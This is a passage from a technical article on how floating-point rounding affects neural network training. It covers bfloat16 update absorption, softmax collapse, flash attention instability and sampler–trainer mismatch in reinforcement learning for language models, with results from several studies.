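However, the theorem guarantees only that each order of addition has a suitable network, which may differ between orders. Some constructions work in any order. In the lookup table, each threshold step adds only two numbers, and the final sum has only one nonzero term, so the order makes no difference once the network has computed the indicators. A trained network that relies on rounding has no such protection and could lose accuracy on a processor that adds the same numbers in a different order.

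## Rounding error in gradient-based training

The theorems about lookup tables assume that a designer chooses the weights. Most networks get their weights from gradient descent, which is poor at exploiting rounding error because the gradients it follows don't account for rounding. Rounding can still stop training or push the weights in a direction nobody intended.

### One training step in bfloat16

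Take a model with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w. Suppose w is 1, the input is 1.1, the correct output is 1.2 and the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is 0.01. If the software stores and rounds everything in bfloat16, one training step goes as follows:

1. **Forward pass.** The model computes its output. The nearest bfloat16 number to 1.1 is 1.1015625, so the output is 1.1015625.
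2. **Loss.** The software measures the error, here as half the squared difference from the target. It stores the target as 1.203125 and gets a loss of 0.00516 instead of 0.005.
3. **Gradient.** The slope of the loss with respect to w is the difference times the input. It comes to −0.1118 instead of −0.11.
4. **Update.** The software subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so w should become 1.0011. The nearest bfloat16 numbers to 1 are 0.9961 and 1.0078, so w stays at 1.

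The loss and the gradient are wrong by about 3% or less, but the update disappears completely. The next step repeats the same calculation from the same weight, so w never changes, although its best value is about 1.09.

In bfloat16, any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight is lost to absorption. An update between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight may survive, depending on the weight's value and the update's sign. For a weight of 1, an update of 0.001 disappears whether positive or negative.

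### What automatic differentiation misses

Automatic differentiation returns the derivative of the formula the programmer wrote, not of the rounded program, as the threshold (x + 1536) − 1536 showed.

Gradient descent can miss rounding errors that raise the score. Suppose the float16 robot at position 1,000 takes ten steps of length s, and its score is the distance travelled minus an energy penalty of 12s. In exact arithmetic the score is 10s − 12s = −2s, so the best robot stands still. In float16, each step of 0.26 rounds up to 0.5, which gives a distance of 5 and a score of 1.88. A search that compares scores would keep that robot. Automatic differentiation returns a slope of −2 everywhere, so gradient descent would keep shortening the steps, pass through the range where the score is positive, and end at zero.

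This protection is incomplete. The weights can still adapt to rounding, as they did in Tom 7's staircase networks. The backward calculation has its own rounding errors. Gradient descent can also run into rounding error if the exact formula leads there, for example by rewarding ever larger numbers.

### Keeping small updates

The usual remedy for absorption is a float32 master copy of the weights. The software rounds the weights to 16 bits for the forward pass but adds each update to the float32 copy. In the one-weight example, the master copy grows by about 0.0011 per step, and after four steps it rounds to 1.0078 in bfloat16 instead of 1. For a model with 4 billion weights, the copy takes 16 gigabytes of memory.

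Gradients can also underflow before they reach the weights. A gradient of 0.00000001 rounds to zero in float16. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large factor, such as 65,536, before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so the small one becomes about 0.00066 and no longer rounds to zero. The software then divides the gradients by 65,536 in float32 before it updates the weights. bfloat16 rarely needs loss scaling because it has the range of float32.

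Stochastic rounding can preserve small updates without a master copy. When the software adds 0.001 to a bfloat16 weight of 1, it rounds the result up to 1.0078 with a probability of about 13% and otherwise leaves the weight unchanged. After 900 such updates, the weight should be 1.9. With stochastic rounding, it will typically end within about 0.08 of that, whereas rounding to nearest would leave it at 1. The drawback is extra noise in every weight.

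Sometimes a constant in the optimiser causes the trouble. Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, computes each update as

update = learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Standalone 16-bit Neural Network Training*, point out that the default ε in the PyTorch library, 10⁻⁸, rounds to zero in float16. A gradient of 0.0001 also has a square that rounds to zero, so Adam can end up dividing by zero. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, their image classifiers trained entirely in float16 about as accurately as in float32. Float16 keeps updates eight times smaller than bfloat16 does, which may have helped.

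### Robot models that lost most of their updates

Keeping a float32 master copy of the weights has been standard advice for years, but many training recipes leave it out. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Nine had a default or documented recipe that stored the trainable weights in bfloat16 with no float32 copy. Four of the nine trained full weight matrices and would lose between 12% and 94% of updates as large as the learning rate. The other five trained mainly small add-on matrices, at learning rates where updates of that size survive, but Singh did not measure whether smaller updates do.

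Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, is vulnerable to rounding error because it uses small learning rates. Adam's steps are usually no larger than the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. An update of 0.00001 can't change a bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.004. Singh trained part of one model, and 88% of the weights in that part were larger than this. In the runs without a float32 copy of the weights, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights at every check.

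Singh then fine-tuned two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, on simulated tasks with and without the copy. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model and learning rate | Without full float32 copy | With float32 copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, default | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, default, re-planning more often | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| SmolVLA, one tenth of default | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, default | 89.0% | 97.7% |
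| π0.5, one tenth of default | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The largest gaps come from models that had not finished learning: at the lower learning rate, even the runs with a float32 copy did worse than at the default rate. The 4-point gap for SmolVLA with more frequent re-planning is probably a better estimate of what a user of that model would lose. Still, within each comparison, every run with the copy beat every run without it.

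The training loss gave little indication of the problem. For π0.5 at the lower learning rate, the loss fell to 0.25 without a float32 copy of the weights and 0.19 with one, while the success rates were 5% and 81%. The problem could also be missed when reading the code. Singh had marked SmolVLA's default recipe in LeRobot, an open library for robot learning, as safe, but running it showed that one component had inherited bfloat16 from another model's settings, so 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights had no float32 copy.

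### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Absorption also complicated a debate about how reinforcement learning changes language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. It left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning needs few changes because the model trains on text much like what it already produces.

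Retraining two models with the apparently unchanged weights frozen produced models that were nearly identical to the originals and did as well or better on tests. This fits the idea of a small active subnetwork, but it also fits the simpler explanation that rounding hid the other updates from the forward pass, in which case freezing those weights should make little difference.

Their method counted two bfloat16 weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0000076 apart, so a weight of that size could change and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that detects any change in the stored value. It still found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

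Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, as one would expect if rounding had been hiding small updates. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights in float32 removes most of the sparsity without improving performance.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tracked weight updates at each training step. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero, and the optimiser applied its updates to float32 master weights. But after each step, about 99% of the weights rounded to the same bfloat16 number as before. The learning rate was 0.000003. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000003 has only about a 2.5% chance of moving a master weight across a rounding boundary, and many updates are smaller.

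The master weights accumulate these updates until they cross a rounding boundary, so the updates are only delayed. In Singh's runs without a master copy, they were permanently lost. Accumulation also explains why the share of unchanged weights is about 99% for one step but lower for a whole training run.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity of weight updates but doesn't cause the underlying pattern. In five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. For one group of weights, the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 by chance. The extra overlap vanished in layers where the researchers had rotated or rearranged the weights without changing what the model computed. They conclude that the trained model's structure influences which weights change.

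Rounding could also produce some of this pattern. All five runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights were the easiest to change in each run, and Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small. Comparing the float32 updates before any rounding would better separate the two explanations. So far, there is strong evidence that bfloat16 exaggerates the sparsity, but weaker evidence that a separate bias determines where the changes occur.

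Engineers can use this effect to reduce data transfer. Large training systems repeatedly send new weights to the machines that generate text, but they only have to send the bfloat16 values that changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky reduced each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the receiving machine still ended up with exactly the right weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same approach for a model with 30 billion weights and finds that even fewer updates change the stored values in 8-bit formats.

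### A loss that rounds to zero

Gradient descent on a classifier can reach rounding error simply by following the exact formula. A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by their sum. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It can be written as

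loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

where m, the margin, measures how far the correct answer's logit is above the others.

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the logits leaves its predictions unchanged but lowers the loss. If this raises the margin from 5 to 10, the loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.000045. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once their networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradients largely pointed in the direction that scales up the logits.

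In float32, the loss becomes exactly 0 once the margin m exceeds about 16.6, because e⁻ᵐ is then too small to change 1 when the computer adds them, and log(1) = 0. The correct answer's probability also rounds to 1, so the gradient for its logit, which is that probability minus 1, becomes exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The threshold is about 5.5 in bfloat16 and 36.7 in float64.

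Collapse matters most for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. With enough training examples, the network's accuracy on new ones began to rise but stopped rising when collapse set in. Collapse happened earlier in float32 than in float64, and earliest in float16. In a separate test, the researchers set the gradient for the correct answer to zero by hand, and learning stopped in much the same way.

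"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" tests two fixes. StableMax replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, and ⊥Grad removes the part of each gradient that only scales the weights. With either fix, the networks generalised without weight decay, the usual remedy, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. But both fixes would change how the network learns even in exact arithmetic, so their success doesn't isolate rounding as the cause.

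Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, provide a cleaner test because they change only the arithmetic. The gradient for the correct logit can be written in two ways that are equal in exact arithmetic:

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

At a margin of 20, float32 gives 0 for the left side and about −0.000000002 for the right side. Standard software computes the left side. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, accuracy on new examples fell from 61% to 23% after the margins reached the float32 threshold. When the right side was used instead, accuracy kept rising, to 85%.

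Rewriting code in an algebraically equivalent form can break automatic differentiation. An earlier version of the paper included code that returned NaN gradients when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity. Barron and colleagues say that an "over-eager agent" had apparently simplified the code. The simplified code was algebraically equivalent to the original, but it made the software differentiate the logarithm of zero.

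They describe a related error in distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's probabilities. If the student starts as an exact copy, the true gradient is zero and the student should not change. But standard software computes the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways, which leaves a small gradient. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a noticeable step. In bfloat16, the student drifted away from the teacher and became less accurate.

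Softmax collapse can also make the loss jump. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero. After collapse, the correct answer's gradient is zero while the others remain slightly positive, so the output weights slowly drift. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this drift eventually pulls some examples back below the threshold, where their gradients abruptly return. By then Adam has adapted to tiny gradients, so its next steps are about 40 times larger than before and the loss rises sharply. Researchers had seen these jumps since 2022 and usually attributed them to the optimiser. The jumps disappeared when Liu and colleagues calculated the loss, and nothing else, in float64.

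The jumps sometimes help. On modular division, accuracy on new examples rose with each jump and eventually reached 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the jumps move the network out of a poor solution. Gradient descent didn't select this side effect of rounding, however, and on other tasks a jump destroyed most of what the network had learned.

It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. In a training run of a 110-million-parameter model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. When the loss was calculated in float64, the logits grew to an average of 498 instead of 183. Liu and colleagues think that common words push the logits up for a different reason, and that float32 happens to limit this growth. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training.

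### Errors that share a sign in flash attention

Softmax collapse removes a gradient. In another failure, rounding errors kept adding to the gradient in the same direction until training broke down.

A language model uses attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, it scores the other tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of lists of numbers called values. Flash attention, a popular implementation, saves memory by doing this in small blocks. For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2, a small language model, could train normally in bfloat16 with flash attention for several thousand steps before its loss suddenly exploded.

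In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure with a fixed order of training data, then changed one part at a time. Turning off the division into blocks didn't help, but replacing flash attention in the second layer alone did. Computing only the product of the attention weights and the values in float32 also helped.

Before normalising the weights, the software subtracts the highest score from every score and takes the exponential of each result. Every token with the highest score, including any that tie, therefore gets a weight of exactly e⁰ = 1, and its value enters the sum unchanged, as a bfloat16 number. In the affected parts of the network, most of these values were negative.

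Adding two bfloat16 numbers of similar size often gives a result exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers. The tie-breaking rule would normally round about half of these up and half down. But here the sum, which the computer holds in float32 until the end, also included small negative contributions from other tokens. These pushed the ties past the halfway point, so they rounded to the more negative number. In Qiu and Yao's example, the sum is −4.70399, which is 0.00087 below the halfway point (−4.703125) between the neighbouring bfloat16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. The computer therefore stores −4.71875, an error of about −0.015.

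The backward pass multiplies these outputs by their gradients, which tended to be negative in the same places, so the resulting errors were mostly positive. The errors added similar patterns to the weight updates across different tokens and training steps. As with the rising platforms in *Super Mario 64*, errors with the same sign accumulated instead of cancelling. The weights grew abnormally large, and eventually the loss exploded.

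The fix changes the number that the software subtracts from the scores before taking exponentials. When several scores tie for the maximum, the software subtracts a multiple of the maximum, such as twice its value, if the maximum is positive, and zero if it is negative. All the exponentials are then below 1, and the products have more varied digits, so their rounding is no longer biased in one direction. The change has no effect in exact arithmetic, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With the fix, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps, and a larger version for 100,000.

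These experiments are strong evidence that rounding caused this failure, since several changes that would have no effect in exact arithmetic prevented it. Qiu and Yao say that other model types, larger models and 8-bit formats need further study. The rounding errors pushed the weights towards a much higher loss, whereas an exploit would have lowered it.

### Networks that solve physical equations

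A physics-informed neural network learns the solution to an equation, such as one describing how a wave moves. Its loss measures how much its output violates the equation and the starting conditions at a set of sample points. These networks sometimes reach a low loss with a solution that is badly wrong. Researchers had usually blamed local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss.

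Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, trained the same basic network in float32 and float64 on four equations known to cause trouble. The table gives the average error relative to the size of the true solution:

| Equation | Float32 | Float64 |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.6% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% |

Training on the convection problem in float32 failed from all 2,000 random starting points. When Xu and colleagues continued training a failed network in float64, the loss fell slightly further and the error dropped sharply. This suggests that the network had not been stuck in a local minimum, since higher precision alone should not have freed it.

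They blame the stopping rule of their optimiser, L-BFGS, which stops when its changes become smaller than 0.0000001. This is slightly less than the spacing of float32 numbers just above 1, so float32 updates seem to reach zero before training has finished. This explanation is less certain than the results in the table, because the paper compares the threshold with the overall size of the weight vector, but the computer rounds each weight separately, and float32 numbers near 0.01 are only about 0.000000001 apart. Rounding in the loss or in the optimiser's estimate of curvature could also have caused the early stop.

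The broader explanation is also in dispute. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting, in which a network satisfies the equation at the sample points but not between them. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) argues that float64 and better optimisers are not enough. Overfitting seems unlikely to explain the four float32 failures in the table, because those networks had not solved the equation even at the sample points, where their losses were hundreds to tens of thousands of times higher than in float64. But other networks could overfit in float64, and more precision would not help them.

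### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Absorption is much worse in smaller formats. The usual 8-bit formats have 4 or 3 binary digits of precision, so they lose any update smaller than 1/32 or 1/16 of the weight, respectively. The common 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software extends its range by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor, but a small update still can't move a weight from one value to the next.

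Training in 8 or 4 bits usually means using those formats for the large matrix multiplications and keeping more digits elsewhere. Qiu and Yao, citing the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, describe a common arrangement that uses 8-bit arithmetic for the heaviest multiplications and bfloat16 for attention. Nvidia's Hopper chips support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and its newer Blackwell chips add 6-bit and 4-bit formats. Yun and colleagues note that such small formats typically can't train a network on their own. Sarkar and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a language model with 8-bit integer weights by training it with evolution strategies, which have no gradients to underflow.

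In October 2026, Singh sampled 300 published versions of SmolVLA that users had fine-tuned. Of the 291 that contained the full weights of the part that controls the robot, 289 stored them in bfloat16, as LeRobot's default recipe does. Singh compared a sample of the weights from 40 of these with the original model. In the median case, 22% of the sampled weights were bit-for-bit identical to the original.

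## Reinforcement learning when the sampler and the trainer round differently

Softmax collapse and the flash attention failure both happen inside a single training program. Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs, a sampler that generates text and a trainer that computes gradients. They load the same weights but round differently, so they give the same text slightly different probabilities, and this mismatch can be enough to ruin a training run.

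### Two programs with the same weights

A typical training step goes as follows:

1. The sampler writes several answers to each problem, one token at a time, and records the probability it gave each token.
2. A checker scores the answers, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens and changes the weights. Tokens from answers with above-average scores become more likely, and tokens from the other answers less likely.
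4. The sampler loads the new weights.

Engineers use separate programs because the sampler produces one token at a time for each of many problems at once, while the trainer processes whole answers in parallel and needs memory for gradients. Each program has its own kernels, the routines that run operations on a graphics processor. These kernels often add the same numbers in different orders or precisions, and because floating-point addition is not associative, the results differ.

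Most of the differences are tiny, but some change which token is most likely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the open model Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampler wrote "that". With the same weights and the same opening words, the trainer gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break.

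### How batch size changes a sum

Even within one program, identical requests to a language model often produce different text at temperature 0, although the model always picks the most probable token at that setting.

Horace He argues in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that language models usually give different results for the same input because the batch size changes, which is the number of requests that the server processes together. In his account, a common explanation, that the cores of a graphics processor add their results in the unpredictable order in which they finish, doesn't apply. Generating text doesn't require unordered additions, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gives the same bits every time.

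When a batch is large enough to keep every core busy, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. In float16, one core that adds 1,000, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 from left to right gets 1,000, while two cores with two terms each get a total of 1,000.5. Real kernels often keep the running sum in float32, which makes the difference much smaller but doesn't remove it.

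Users can't see how busy a server is, so the variation it causes in a model's output looks random to them. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

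All 1,000 answers were identical when He used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an attention kernel can always divide 1,000 stored tokens into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the idle cores. In a speed test on a smaller model, batch-invariant kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

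Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, with two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024:

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
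|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, so an early difference has more time to grow. In one example, "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less probable in another (46.64% to 46.65%). A different word can lead the model to a different line of reasoning. The first model's answers to the same question varied in length with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

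The small test exaggerates the problem, since one AIME question is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the first model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Still, a developer who tried all 12 set-ups and published the best score would benefit from rounding error without improving the model. Yuan and colleagues recommend float32 for single runs at temperature 0, and offer a method that stores the weights in bfloat16 but computes in float32.

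### From one token to a whole answer

For a single token, the probability ratio is

ratio = trainer's probability / sampler's probability.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so the logarithms add up. Suppose the two log-probabilities differ by 0.01 at every token, always in the same direction, which means the probabilities differ by about 1%. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the log differences add up to 10, so the two probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of about 22,000.

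- If the differences are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. The two programs then disagree about the whole answer by a factor of about 1.4.
- If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10, and the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Some bias is unavoidable because the sampler chooses the tokens. If rounding makes a token slightly too likely in the sampler, that token appears slightly too often. The sampler's log-probabilities for its own text are therefore higher on average than the trainer's. The average difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the errors are independent and about 0.01 in size, the divergence is only about 0.00005 per token, or 0.05 over 1,000 tokens.

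Measured values are larger. Thinking Machines reports a divergence of around 0.001 in a healthy run, which adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, a factor of 2.7. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2, where the divergence was around 0.013 and the reward collapsed at about step 20. If 0.013 is the average per token, it adds up to 13 over 1,000 tokens, a factor of about 440,000. A few tokens with very large errors may account for most of that average, so many answers could be much less affected.

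### Learning from a difference in rounding

A mismatch can change the weights even when every choice earns the same reward. Suppose the model must choose between tokens A and B, and both always earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each token a probability of 50%, but the sampler gives A 51%. Each A pushes the weights towards A as hard as each B pushes them towards B, so an average of 51 A's and 49 B's per 100 samples leaves a small net push towards A. The update makes A more likely in both the sampler and the trainer. If the sampler still gives A a higher probability than the trainer does, the next update pushes in the same direction.

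Most methods subtract the average reward first, which would remove the drift in this example. But the drift can return partway through an answer, when the words so far make success more or less likely than average. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) proposes calculating the expected drift and subtracting it. In tests on models with 0.6 billion and 30 billion parameters, this matched or outperformed the leading corrections based on the probability ratio.

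### Correcting with the probability ratio

The standard correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the token's probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. A token with a probability of 30% in the trainer and 20% in the sampler gets a weight of 1.5. On average, this makes up for the sampler choosing it too rarely.

Correcting each token separately does not account for the fact that the sampler also generated the tokens before it. Using the ratio for the whole answer does, but that ratio can be so large that a few answers dominate the gradient. In practice, researchers cap large ratios or discard the tokens or answers that have them, which brings back some bias.

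A fixed cap also treats equal disagreements unequally. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that

ratio = p + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and r is the trainer's odds divided by the sampler's. If r is 3, the ratio is 1.2 for a token with p = 0.9 and 2.8 for one with p = 0.1. A cap of 2 would change only the second, although the two programs disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues instead cap r, at 3.3 by default.

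The method was itself vulnerable to rounding error. For tokens with a probability close to 1, the cap became narrower than the precision of the stored log-probabilities, so it cut off rounding error instead of real differences between the sampler and the trainer. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 34.8% to 29.0%, below the 31.0% of a run with no correction. Setting a minimum width for the cap solved the problem.

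Even with a perfect correction, training improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users get the sampler's version. *Sampler Replay* (2026) therefore proposes improving that version.

### Using float16 instead of bfloat16

Rounding errors in float16 are an eighth as large as in bfloat16. Qi, Liu and colleagues found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) that switching both the sampler and the trainer to float16 made the difference between their log-probabilities for whole answers about 24 times smaller.

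They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could initially solve each of these in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They tested two software frameworks, and where the table has two figures, there is one for each:

| Format | Correction | Highest training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
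| bfloat16 | None | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| bfloat16 | Each token, capped | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| bfloat16 | Whole answer, discarded above a limit | 95% | Stable but slow |
| float16 | Whole answer, no limit | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the last two methods scored 34% and 39%. Float16 doesn't seem to make the model itself better at mathematics, since before this training it scored 29.9% on the same test in bfloat16, 30.9% in float16 and 28.4% in float32. The benefit more likely comes from closer agreement between the sampler and the trainer. In support of this, Qi and colleagues found that training was stable when they kept the trainer in bfloat16 but ran the sampler in float32, although sampling took nearly three times as long.

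Qi and colleagues say that float16 "virtually" eliminates the mismatch, but when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in float16 for *Beyond Precision*, the run collapsed much as it had in bfloat16. In the same paper's bfloat16 experiments, capping each token's ratio was the only correction that prevented collapse, whereas Qi and colleagues found that this correction failed and that discarding whole answers worked. The two teams used different models, and Qi and colleagues made four updates per batch of answers instead of one, so neither ranking of the corrections is likely to hold everywhere.

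### Making the arithmetic identical

The most direct remedy is to make the sampler and the trainer produce exactly the same bits. This also allows a controlled experiment in which only the rounding changes.

The study that found the colon example built a sampler of this kind, called VeXact, and compared it with vLLM, a popular sampler with different kernels. In one experiment, on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training reward with vLLM began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact it kept rising, to 0.753. Experiments on smaller models, with other random seeds, gave the same overall result. This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse and is not just a symptom of one.

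The same experiments show that the usual measurements can miss the problem. Some training methods compare the model's current probabilities with its probabilities before the update. When the trainer recomputed the earlier probabilities, the measured divergence between the two stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, while the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40. Taking the earlier probabilities from the sampler's records made the divergence visible, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

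Training is slower when the sampler and the trainer use identical arithmetic. When Jiang matched them on a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, each training step took 25% longer. The reward was not meaningfully better after 50 steps, but that may be too few to show a benefit, since the vLLM run in the VeXact study did not start to fail until step 280.

The sampler and trainer are much harder to match in some models, such as those that use linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute. Trainers process text in chunks for these models, while samplers go token by token. The two methods are equal in exact arithmetic, but Jiang found outputs that differed by as much as 0.25. Using the token-by-token method for both would make training such a layer 4.4 times slower. Jiang's compromise computes the chunks in parallel but keeps the token-by-token order within each, which makes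 training 1.4 times slower.

Splitting a model over a different number of processors also changes the order of additions within its sums. Zhang, Ding and colleagues solve this with a fixed tree of additions that gives bit-identical results for any number of processors.

### Smaller updates

Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose float16 run collapsed, treat the mismatch as an optimisation problem. In their bfloat16 runs, the mismatch grew sharply at around step 300, when accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its value kept the mismatch small with the same number format and kernels, so its size depends on the weights as well as the arithmetic.

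Starting with a low learning rate would waste time, so they reduce it during training. The warning sign is a sudden increase in the length of the answers, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual error may be far below it.

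Their rule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the increase in length. This stabilised training in both bfloat16 and float16. However, the 1.8 comes from only two models, and in one of them an interval that was slightly too long delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### What works on larger models

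Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process the token, so the calculation continues with different weights. Higher precision makes these switches rarer without reducing their effects. Yu and colleagues found that, in a mixture-of-experts model, rounding alone explained most of the small discrepancies, while different choices of experts greatly increased the number of extreme ones.

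They compared nine remedies on three of these models. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for four of their training runs:

| Model | No correction | float16 | Fixed cap on the ratio | Cap on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.1% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

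Float16 made almost no difference in this comparison. Qi and colleagues had reported clear gains from it on the base version of the largest model, so the benefit seems to depend on the training set-up. The comparison provides little evidence about preventing collapse, because even the uncorrected runs ended with better average scores than the original models. It also did not test identical arithmetic in the sampler and trainer, or learning-rate control.

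The evidence for stable training is strongest for identical arithmetic in the sampler and the trainer, because the VeXact experiments isolate its effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. According to Jiang, Fireworks also had a stable run on GLM-5.2 after matching the two programs. Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* describes the match as exact for training with small add-on matrices. However, the company sells this service, and a single stable run is weak evidence.

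Large systems will probably still need ratio corrections. To save time, they often let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates them, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that matching the arithmetic can't fix the resulting difference. Some systems also run the sampler in 8 bits for speed, deliberately accepting a larger mismatch and then correcting for it, as described in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). In the VeXact study, capping the ratios of single tokens and rejecting whole answers with a large mismatch gave nearly the same rewards as the exact sampler. The researchers add that it is hard to choose the limits without an exact run to compare against.

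### Exploited or only destabilised

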